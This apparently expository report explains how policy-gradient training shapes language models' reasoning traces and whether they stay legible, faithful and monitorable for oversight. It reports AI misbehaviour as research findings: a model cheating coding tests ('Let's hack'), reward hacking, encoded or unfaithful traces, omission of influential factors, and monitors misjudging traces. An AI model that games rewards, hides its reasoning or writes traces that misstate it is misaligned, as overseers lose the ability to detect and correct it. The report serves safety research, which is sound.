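# Training language models by policy gradient to write useful reasoning, and whether that reasoning stays readable

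## What is being trained, and what would it mean for the reasoning to stay readable?

Many large language models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that score a model's attempts and make the high-scoring ones more likely. In the training this report covers, reasoning scores well if it helps the model reach or predict the right answer, whether or not a person can read it. The reasoning usually starts out as ordinary prose, because the models first learned to write from human text, but during training some models have shifted towards mixed languages, missing words or apparent nonsense.

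This matters in practice because developers read the text to find misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a second language model that read a frontier model's reasoning during training on coding tasks and flagged attempts to cheat the tests that check whether code works. The model often wrote its plan to cheat in plain English, including the phrase "Let's hack", and the monitor was far more effective when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. OpenAI lists such monitoring among its safeguards both during training and after release. The models that most need monitoring are also the ones that go through this kind of training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and institutes, warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training that relies heavily on rewards for answers might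 no longer favour legible text, especially if developers scale it up.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives "three" a probability of 0.5 after a question, and gives "hundred" a probability of 0.2 after "three", it gives "three hundred" a probability of 0.1. The same calculation works on text the model didn't generate, so a developer can measure the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer, with or without reasoning in front of it.

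A reasoning trace, also commonly called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Researchers first got such traces by asking for them, with prompts such as "think step by step". Reasoning models write them because they were trained to. In both cases, the trace becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next, so a different trace can lead to a different answer.

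### Why writing helps

Nearly all frontier systems use the transformer, a neural network made of a stack of layers. The model runs through the stack once for every token it produces, and the number of layers stays the same however hard the question is. Information moves up from layer to layer and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a high layer back down to a low one, except through the text. Each token that comes out at the top is fed back in at the bottom on the next run, so the model can build on a result once it has written it down. Korbak and colleagues call this use of the trace "working memory".

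Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the argument precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a reasoning trace, a transformer's depth limits how many computations it can do one after another, and writing T steps raises that limit to T. They proved that a transformer of constant depth and precision that writes T steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. They also trained transformers on tasks in which each step needs the previous result, such as composing permutations or repeatedly squaring a number. A fairly shallow network could do these tasks with written steps, but without them the models needed great depth or failed.

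The number of reasoning steps needed depends on the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from problems that a transformer cannot solve in general if it answers at once, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory. One example is determining whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another. A number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input length barely helps. A number proportional to the input length lets the model imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates a single state. These results concern what some setting of the network's weights could do, and they don't establish whether training would find that setting.

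The cap on unwritten computation is also not especially low. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a model can run between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at full input length, their upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. The true depths may be lower, and each layer uses many operations, so these figures are not counts of reasoning steps. More importantly, the calculation treats every token as readable. If the tokens carried a code that nobody could read, the opaque stretches would join up across the whole trace. The fixed-depth argument is therefore a reason to expect long reasoning to pass through the text, but not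 a reason to expect the text to be in English. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the habit of using human language that models pick up when they first learn from human text.

Extra tokens can improve a model's answers even when they are meaningless and so of no use to a reader. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list sum to zero. It solved the task with a row of dots before the answer but failed without them, and it learned to use the dots only after specific, dense supervision. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found the effect in large models without any such training. On small systems of equations, putting dots or counting sequences between question and answer raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model, from 31% to 61%. Dots give the network more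 room to compute in parallel, but Pfau and colleagues argue that they do not help with the inherently serial problems that written intermediate results make solvable.

### What the training adjusts

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible next moves, which here are tokens. During training, the policy generates a trace and an answer for a question. The trace is sampled, so another one for the same question will usually be different. The reward is a number that scores the result.

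An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or on how well the model predicts it. It might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the probability the model assigns to the known answer after the trace. A trace reward is a reward or penalty that depends on the text of the trace, such as a deduction for switching languages.

A policy gradient method then raises the probability of sampled text in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. A negative advantage lowers the probability. The baseline is often the average reward over several traces for the same question, and developers often rescale the advantage. Under a pure outcome reward, the wording of a trace affects its reward only by affecting the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the process as, in effect, a search for the traces most useful for reaching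 a high-reward answer.

To limit how far this search can go, many developers keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. They train the policy with a KL penalty, which uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the policy's distribution over text moves away from the reference model's. It protects readability only indirectly, because it measures difference from a model that writes ordinary language and gives unusual strings low probability.

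### Four properties that are easy to confuse

"Readable" can mean several things. A reasoning trace is informative if reading it makes a model or person more likely to reach the correct answer. It is legible if a competent human can follow it. It is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if an overseer can use it to determine the properties of the model's behaviour that matter.

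A model is asked "What is 17 × 23?", and somebody has left a grader's note in the prompt with the answer, 391. The overseer wants to know whether the model took its answer from the note. The model answers 391 in all of the invented traces below.

| Trace | What produced the answer | Informative | Legible | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "vint sal tor" | Multiplication in a private code: "vint" is 340, "sal" is 51, "tor" adds them | To the model only | No | Yes | No |
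| "This is a multiplication, so it needs some care." | Multiplication inside the network, with no help from the trace | No | Yes | No | No |
| "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, which makes 391." | Copying from the note | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The note gives 391. 17 × 25 = 425, less 34 is 391. They agree, so I'll use the note." | Copying from the note, whatever the check came to | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

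An outcome reward encourages only the first of these properties, and only with the model itself as the reader. By that measure, the private code does as well as the schoolbook working. The same schoolbook working in the third row would be faithful if the model had really multiplied. The fourth trace misstates why the model settled on 391, but it still contains the information the overseer wanted.

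Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because nobody can fully read the computation inside a network. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) instead scores legibility and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. A legible trace can still contain confused reasoning, and an illegible trace can have full coverage once somebody decodes it. The paper gives the lowest legibility score to a trace written wholly in a different language from the question. That rule makes sense for the user who asked, but the looser standard of a competent human reader works better for judging what training has done to a model, because a translator can recover reasoning that switches into Chinese but not reasoning written as "vint sal tor".

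Monitorability depends on the overseer as well as on the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied traces in which open models analysed program code for security flaws. For one model, they found some evidence, though not strong, that a reasoning step in the trace corresponded to something inside the network that affected the verdict. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged that model's analyses, given the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. The jury matched the human grade in 42% of the test cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case it unanimously accepted a confident account of a memory overflow that human reviewers rejected as technically wrong, although the text was legible enough for a better judge to catch the error.

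### How a trace can fail its reader

The most obvious failure is a trace that people cannot read. Drift is the gradual movement of traces away from ordinary human language during training. When the strange text is useful to the model, as in the private code above, it is encoded reasoning. But drift can also produce text that the model ignores, and a reader who sees only the trace cannot easily tell which kind it is.

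A trace can also be readable but inaccurate about how the model reached its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) found two parallel paths inside Claude as it added 36 and 59, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Asked afterwards how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation came after the answer, so it is not strictly a reasoning trace. But when Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, its written steps sometimes claimed a calculation that the researchers found no evidence of inside the network. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often come with invalid traces, even when there is no monitor to evade, and more often on harder problems. An invalid trace may still be faithful, since the model may really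 have made errors that cancelled out, but it is a poor guide to why the answer was right.

The hardest failure to spot is omission, where every sentence may be clear and true but the one fact the overseer needs is missing. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured omission on a difficult medical-diagnosis task. They compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given patient attribute in the prompt, and kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the traces almost never mentioned that influence.

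The network's fixed depth explains how this can happen. A diagnosis may need a long trace, for example to convert laboratory values into familiar units, while a patient attribute can change the result within a single pass through the network, without appearing in the trace. Bürger and colleagues expect such omissions to disappear when the hidden factor itself takes many consecutive passes to process, barring deliberate concealment or illegible text, but they have not tested this. How reassuring their prediction is depends on whether dangerous behaviour also needs long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks do, especially those that involve planning and avoiding detection, but they leave the general question open.

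## How does a policy gradient teach a model to write reasoning that helps prediction?

A short calculation turns an outcome reward into a change in the model, and most methods in use are variations on it.

### The objective

Call the question q, the reasoning trace z and the correct answer a. The model writes a given trace with probability π(z|q). With that trace in front of it, the model then gives the correct answer the probability p(a|q,z). One network usually does both jobs, but separate letters keep the writing of the trace apart from the answering. A simple aim for training is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

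J = E_z[ log p(a|q,z) ]

E_z is the average over all the traces the model might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. The logarithm is zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability of one, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, note that this reward needs only a reference answer and one pass of the model over it, so there is no need to sample an answer or write a program to check it. Models are also trained on this kind of score when they first learn to predict text.

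A developer wants the model to have a high overall chance of giving the correct answer, averaged over the traces it might write. The logarithm of that chance is log E_z[ p(a|q,z) ], and J can never exceed it. This follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the average of the logarithms of several numbers is at most the logarithm of their average, and the two are equal only if the numbers are all the same. J is therefore a lower bound on log E_z[ p(a|q,z) ], and raising J raises the minimum value this logarithm can have.

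The gap between J and the logarithm of the overall chance grows when traces differ more in how useful they are. Suppose half of a model's traces give the correct answer a probability of 0.98 and the other half a probability of 0.0001. The overall chance is about 0.49, whose logarithm is -0.71, but J is about -4.6. Training on J therefore strongly discourages traces that make the correct answer very unlikely, even when good traces are common.

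### Why the gradient has two terms

Developers normally train a network by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the result. This requires every step to be smooth, and drawing a token is not. If a small change in the weights raises the probability of the word "twenty" from 0.30 to 0.31, the drawn token either stays the same or changes to a different one, so backpropagation can't get a useful gradient through the draw. Summing over every possible trace would avoid the problem, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 traces of just 100 tokens, which is too many to sum.

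A policy gradient gets round this by adjusting the probabilities of traces instead of the traces themselves. Written out as a sum, the objective is:

J = Σ_z π(z|q) · log p(a|q,z)

Both factors depend on the network's weights, so the product rule of calculus gives one piece for each. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, ∇π equals π · ∇log π. That identity turns the sum back into an average, which a program can estimate from a handful of sampled traces:

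∇J = E_z[ log p(a|q,z) · ∇log π(z|q) + ∇log p(a|q,z) ]

The part before the plus sign, the trace term, is the direction that would make the sampled trace more likely, multiplied by the reward. The part after it, the answer term, is ordinary supervised learning. It trains the model to predict the correct answer with the trace as fixed input, so backpropagation can compute its gradient directly.

This kind of training therefore changes both how the model writes traces and how it uses them to predict answers. If the model's traces start to contain an odd abbreviation, the answer term trains the model to infer the answer from it, and the trace term can then favour the abbreviation because it has become useful. Encoded reasoning could develop this way. The answer term can also teach the model to ignore the trace and answer from the question alone, which is why some researchers hide the question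 from the model that predicts the answer.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the program samples both a trace and an answer, then multiplies the direction that makes them more likely by the reward. The update has no separate answer term, but the model still learns to answer because a correct answer reinforces its own tokens as well as those of the trace.

### Comparing traces for the same question

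The reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never positive. On its own, it would push down the probability of every sampled trace, though less for the good ones. Over infinitely many samples these updates would average out correctly, because the probabilities of all traces must sum to one, but over a few samples the result is very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes much of the noise, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the trace being scored.

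An earlier method, proximal policy optimisation, trains another network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The program samples a group of outputs for the same question, scores each one and converts the rewards to advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

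Every token in an output receives that output's advantage, whether or not the token helped. A useless phrase in a successful trace therefore becomes more likely, until it appears in enough unsuccessful traces to cancel the effect. GRPO limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. It divides each token's new probability by its probability under the model that generated it, and stops pushing the probability further once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1.

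For example, four traces for one question might give the correct answer log-probabilities of -0.2, -0.7, -1.6 and -2.3, which have a mean of -1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.81. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from rewarding the plain probability of the correct answer, and with those from a 0/1 reward when only traces A and B lead to correct answers.

| Trace | Log-probability of correct answer | Probability | Advantage with log-probability reward | Advantage with probability reward | Advantage with 0/1 reward |
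|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.2 | 0.82 | +1.24 | +1.48 | +1 |
| B | -0.7 | 0.50 | +0.62 | +0.33 | +1 |
| C | -1.6 | 0.20 | -0.49 | -0.72 | -1 |
| D | -2.3 | 0.10 | -1.36 | -1.09 | -1 |

In the example, the mean probability is about 0.40, and its logarithm is about -0.91. The mean of the logarithms is -1.2, so the gap in the bound is about 0.3.

The 0/1 reward is the same for A and B, although A makes the correct answer far more likely. It also depends partly on luck, since B leads to a correct answer only half the time. Averaged over many draws, the 0/1 reward equals the probability reward, so the probability reward gives the same information with less noise. Unlike the other two, the log-probability reward clearly separates small probabilities. It scores D far below the other traces, and it would still distinguish between the traces if all four probabilities were a thousand times smaller.

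If a model answers a hard question correctly once in 64 attempts, with rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gives the correct output an advantage of about +7.9 and each of the others about -0.13, so the model learns a lot from a rare success. If all 64 attempts fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

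*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, scored them with a learned reward model, and added a KL penalty. The iterative version of its method replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves within a round but not over the whole of training. Some later recipes omit the penalty, including *Reasoning Curriculum*, which drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). These recipes lack even the penalty's indirect pull towards ordinary language.

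### Keeping the traces that worked

Training a model on its own successful reasoning predates GRPO. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and a few examples of worked reasoning. In each round, the model wrote a trace and an answer for every training question, and *STaR* kept the traces that led to correct answers. For questions the model got wrong, *STaR* gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and added the result to the training set with the hint removed. It then trained a fresh copy of the original model on this set and used that copy for the next round.

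Without the hints, this filter is roughly a policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1. A trace that leads to a wrong answer adds nothing to the gradient, just as if it had been discarded. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) notes that STaR's objective is similar to those of GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm. Unlike GRPO, STaR has no negative advantages, so it never directly lowers the probability of a bad trace.

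STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the scores were 10.7% and 5.8%. The traces did not seem to become worse to read in a small preliminary study. Its 20 crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank a STaR trace above one from the untrained model as a justification for the same correct answer.

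But the same experiments also showed early signs of trouble. With five choices per question, a model that guesses is right about a fifth of the time, so the filter keeps some traces whose reasoning has nothing to do with the answer. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied traces, the model more often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and on arithmetic its written working diverged "into meaninglessness" as training continued. They also found that later traces looked less and less like the original examples, which they called drift. Keeping those examples in the prompt while sampling greatly reduced it.

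*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) gives the approach a firmer statistical basis with a method called TRICE. It treats the trace as a latent variable, meaning one that influences the data but is never observed. The dataset contains only questions and answers, so the model has to infer what reasoning might connect them. TRICE maximizes the log of the overall probability of a correct answer, which J only bounds. Its gradient is an average of ∇log π(z|q) over traces, weighting each trace by its probability given the question and the correct answer. In the four-trace example, A, B, C and D would receive about 51%, 31%, 12% and 6% of the weight.

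TRICE samples from that distribution by storing one trace for each question. The model writes the first trace with the answer as a hint, then samples a new one without the hint. If the new trace leads to the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. The model learns from the stored trace, so it can still learn from a hard question after a failed attempt, provided that an earlier trace succeeded. An additional correction lets the model learn from failed traces too, by making them less likely.

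Phan and colleagues also explain why STaR tends to neglect hard questions. Maximising the chance of success, rather than its logarithm, multiplies each question's gradient by the model's current chance of solving it, so a question that the model solves 1% of the time counts for a hundredth as much as it would under the log objective. Across 27 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, TRICE averaged 72.8% and STaR 62.0%. On GSM8K they scored 74.7% and 53.5%, but a simpler method that sampled four traces per question and learned from the correct ones scored 77.9%. Phan and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2-M model and trained only a prefix added to its input. They did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) relies on the same link between learning from correct traces and raising the logarithm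 of the success rate.

Phan and colleagues also tried training a helper model, which could see the correct answer, to propose traces, but they abandoned the approach. In some runs the helper learned to write nothing. With more careful tuning, it learned to write ordinary-looking reasoning and then paste in the correct answer at the very end, whether or not the reasoning led to it. These traces were legible and scored as correct, but the text before the answer no longer contributed to it.

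### From questions to ordinary text

STaR and TRICE need questions with known answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement by using whatever text comes next in a web page as the answer. After every token, the model samples several short thoughts, 8 to 16 tokens long in many of the experiments. A small extra network sets how much the prediction of the next token relies on the thought. The reward for a thought is the log-probability of the next few real tokens, compared with the average over the other thoughts at the same position. The training objective also includes an ordinary prediction loss, which serves as the answer term.

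After training on mathematical web pages, Mistral 7B improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, with no training on either test. Training on more general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Thoughts made little difference for most tokens and helped mainly with those that were hard to predict, such as the name of the theorem needed for the next step of a proof.

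Quiet-STaR does not explicitly train the model to make its thoughts readable. Zelikman and colleagues expected the thoughts to be at least partly understandable because they come from a model trained on language, but the published examples are mixed. One thought usefully recalls a fragment of a chemical equation, while another reads "in some sense - to be the more difficult", which is close to a guess at how the sentence will continue. Zelikman and colleagues also noticed that thoughts seemed more coherent when the reward covered several future tokens instead of one, though they did not measure this. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) gradually trained the model to predict without writing thoughts at all.

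To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek returned to questions with checkable answers. It began with a pretrained model and did not first train it to imitate worked solutions. For each question the model sampled a trace and an answer, and policy gradient updates trained it on a reward that covered only correctness and format. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) describes the reward used for the closely related DeepSeek-R1. Special markers open and close a block of thinking, and part of the reward encourages the model to close each block properly. Only the text outside the block goes to the verifier, the program that checks the answer. The format reward therefore depends on the trace only through its markers, and the model can write anything between them. R1-Zero's traces came to mix languages.

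Two projects later that year brought reinforcement learning back to ordinary text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, had a model sample a trace before predicting the next token of a passage and rewarded it for predicting correctly. They report that accuracy at predicting the next token rose consistently with more training. *RLP* (2025) uses a graded reward:

reward = log p(next token | context, trace) − log p(next token | context)

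The reward is zero if the trace makes no difference to the prediction and negative if it makes the prediction worse. A model therefore gains nothing by writing a trace before a token it could already predict. The prediction without a trace serves as the baseline. *RLP* reports that this training raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by 19% across eight mathematics and science benchmarks. Zelikman and colleagues had tested much the same baseline in Quiet-STaR and found that it worked well, but comparing several thoughts with each other worked slightly better. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) extends the target from the next token to the next segment of a document.

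These methods need neither a question nor a verifier, so they make much more text usable for reinforcement learning on reasoning. They also widen the range of material on which an outcome reward can shape reasoning traces that nobody reads.

### Answer likelihood as the reward in 2026

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these rewards. They trained two models with three billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers, using groups of 32 traces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model picks its most likely token at each step ("greedy") and when it draws tokens at random from its distribution ("sampled").

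| Model and problem set | 0/1 reward, greedy | Log-probability reward, greedy | 0/1 reward, sampled | Log-probability reward, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 25.8 |

The log-probability reward does about as well as the 0/1 reward on greedy answers, and clearly better in one case out of four. With only two training runs per setting, the smaller differences mean little. It does worse on sampled answers in every case, by 7 to 13 percentage points. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that because the log-probability reward penalizes confident mistakes so severely, the model learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer, which makes wrong answers more likely when the program draws one at random.

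The same hedging is an advantage when measured by perplexity, which expresses how surprising the model finds the correct answer, with 1 meaning no surprise. Llama's perplexity on MATH was 13.9 after training with the 0/1 reward, 2.2 after training with the log-probability reward, and 2.6 after supervised training to answer without a trace. On these problems, then, the traces produced with the log-probability reward made the correct answer more predictable than it was without them.

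The results were very different for long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same models on mathematical proofs and general instructions, for which no verifier exists. The plain probability reward failed because a model has almost no chance of reproducing a long reference answer word for word. The log-probability reward improved predictions, but the traces nearly disappeared. On proofs, Llama's traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and its perplexity ended at 3.04, the same as for a model trained to answer without a trace.

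Kwiatkowski and colleagues cannot fully explain why the reasoning traces get shorter. Early in training, shorter traces coincided with higher probabilities for the correct answer, which would explain the initial drop in length. Length later recovered on short-answer problems but never on proofs. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short traces preserved the reasoning but made the predictions worse. One possible explanation is that the network can compute while it writes a long answer, so a separate trace adds little. Another is that long traces take longer to train. Kwiatkowski and colleagues support the second explanation with earlier work on JEPO, a method that rewards a whole group of traces by the logarithm of their mean probability. JEPO eventually beat supervised training on long answers, after roughly ten times as much training.

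This result matters as much as the gains on short answers to anyone who hopes to read the reasoning. A reward for predicting the answer does not guarantee that the model will write a trace, because if its early traces don't help, the easiest way to improve is to stop writing them.

*GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability reward because 0/1 scores give too little information about how good each trace was. Its program replaces the model's answer with the correct one and measures the probability the model assigns to it after the reasoning.

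This likelihood must belong to an answer the model cannot change. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a reward for the likelihood of the model's own response under the reference model, given only when the response passed a verifier. The model learned to write predictable text. Average response length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the share of distinct token pairs fell from 0.71 to 0.18, and rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. High probability under a model that writes ordinary language is evidently not enough to make text worth reading.

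### When reward alone makes thinking worth learning

Writing a trace brings no reward in itself, so it is not obvious that reinforcement learning should produce one. Hanna and Corrado studied this with a mathematical model called a thought Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that observes a state of the world, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state. Their model adds thought states and thought actions. A thought action changes only the agent's thought state and earns no reward. In a language model, the tokens of the trace are thought actions and the tokens of the final answer are actions in the world.

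The analysis assumes that each thought action has a fixed effect on the thought state, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can reach a positive reward from anywhere. It also assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks, and that every step, including a thinking step, slightly reduces the value of later rewards.

Under these assumptions, a perfect policy never thinks, because if thinking would lead the agent to a good action, the policy would take that action immediately and avoid the delay. Thinking can still emerge before the policy is perfect. Hanna and Corrado prove that a step of policy improvement switches from acting to thinking only if the agent's existing policy does better from the new thought state. On this account, reinforcement learning finds thoughts that trigger abilities the agent already has, rather than creating reasoning from nothing, and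 the agent stops thinking when the delay from another step would outweigh the gain.

The result that perfect policies don't think does not automatically apply to language models, because it assumes that a policy can attach any action to any state, however much computation that would take. A transformer has fixed depth, so it can't solve some problems without writing out steps, and it would still need to think about those problems even after ideal training. Hanna and Corrado leave the study of agents with limited capacity to future work.

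They then tested whether language models meet the condition that thinking should improve the existing policy. Eleven open models added five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out in the prompt. The partial sums helped every model, raising accuracy from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 49% for Llama-2-7b. This is limited evidence for the condition, because the researchers supplied the correct partial sums. It shows that the models can use good intermediate results, but not that they would write them. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning.

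Hanna and Corrado first trained a transformer to imitate an agent that moved around a simulated five-by-five grid. The agent produced the symbol A before heading for the bottom right corner and B before heading for the top left. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model a new task, visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left. Models without the earlier training learned nothing, because they never came across the reward. The pretrained model learned quickly if it could produce the symbols. It wrote A, went to the first corner, wrote B and went to the second.

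The symbols kept the meanings they had picked up in the earlier training because those meanings made them useful. By analogy, this is a reason to expect a language model to begin with readable reasoning, because ordinary words already trigger its abilities. But when Hanna and Corrado blocked the symbols, the pretrained model still learned the task, though more slowly. Moving down two or three times in a row tended to make it continue towards the bottom right corner, so a run of ordinary moves could have the same effect as the letter A.

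## Can training force the answer to depend on the written reasoning?

A model that can see both the question and its own reasoning trace can learn to ignore the trace and answer from the question alone. Anyone monitoring the trace would then be reading text that had no effect on the answer.

One remedy is to remove the question before the model answers. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a trace with the question in view and then predict the answer from the trace alone. The name refers to Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the trace. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar name for a method meant to reduce computation by shortening the context. That method keeps the question but regularly discards most of the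 earlier reasoning.

Viteri and colleagues train for informative traces rather than faithful ones, because a program can measure informativeness from inputs and outputs alone. They know of no formal definition of faithfulness specific enough to train on, and they do not claim to make traces faithful.

### How the training works

Markovian training drops the question q from p(a|q,z), the probability of the correct answer after the trace, and compares the result with a frozen baseline:

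reward = ln p(a|z) − ln p₀(a|z₀)

Here p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and z₀ is the trace that this copy writes for the same question. The paper's own notation for the first term is ln π(ans|CoT). One round of training goes like this:

1. The model reads the question, along with an instruction that states how many tokens it may write, and samples several traces in parallel.
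2. The frozen copy writes its own trace for the same question.
3. The program removes the question. The model reads each of its traces and assigns a probability to the correct answer, and the frozen copy does the same with its trace.
4. The program computes the rewards and rescales them across the batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, much as GRPO does.
5. The program updates the model with the two-term gradient, giving the trace term and the answer term equal weight. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 holds the model near the original.

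If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 after its trace, and the frozen copy of the original model gives it 0.2, the reward is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A reward of zero means the model predicts the answer from its own trace no better than the frozen copy did.

The length limit matters because the question has been removed, so the trace has to hold everything the model needs to answer. Viteri and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. In their experiments on Wikipedia, the model reads 200 tokens of an article, writes 50, and then predicts the next 100 from those 50. The trace is too short to hold all the text the model has to predict.

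In mathematics the answer is much shorter than the trace, so the model has room to state the answer in the trace, and does. In an early version of the work, Mistral 7B learned to add fifteen numbers, and up to 90% of its traces contained the correct total. A trace that gives only the total earns the same reward as one that shows the working. The model shows the working because it can rarely find the total otherwise.

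The early version also used a frozen copy of the original model as the reader that predicted the answers, so training improved only the writing. In the current version, the same weights write and read, and training improves both skills. A frozen reader can use only text the original model could already interpret, so a private code is less likely to develop.

### What hiding the question costs

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The last column shows results for Markovian training without the answer term.

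| Test | Before training | Markovian | Question visible | Markovian, no answer term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects, multiple choice) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 46.6 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 40.7 |
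| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 81.0 |
| Mean | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 | 62.0 |

Hiding the question lowers the mean score by 3.6 percentage points, with nearly all of the drop coming from MMLU and GSM8K. On the other three tests, the differences are smaller than the paper's margins of error. Those margins seem to account only for the choice of test questions, but results also vary between training runs. Three GSM8K runs using the early version's recipe finished at 58.2%, 62.9% and 69.1%, a wider spread than the 6.2-point gap between the two methods on that test. The 13.2-point gap on MMLU is harder to attribute to chance.

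Some of the jump from the untrained model's 19.6% to 57.1% probably comes from learning to finish within the length limit and to put the answer where the reader can use it, rather than from better mathematics. The untrained model also had to work with a hidden question and a length limit, and it did badly with both in the published examples. When asked to add fifteen numbers, it used all its allowed length on general advice about addition. When asked how much more a large frog weighs than a small one, it set up an equation and stopped there. The trained model stated the answer within the limit in both cases.

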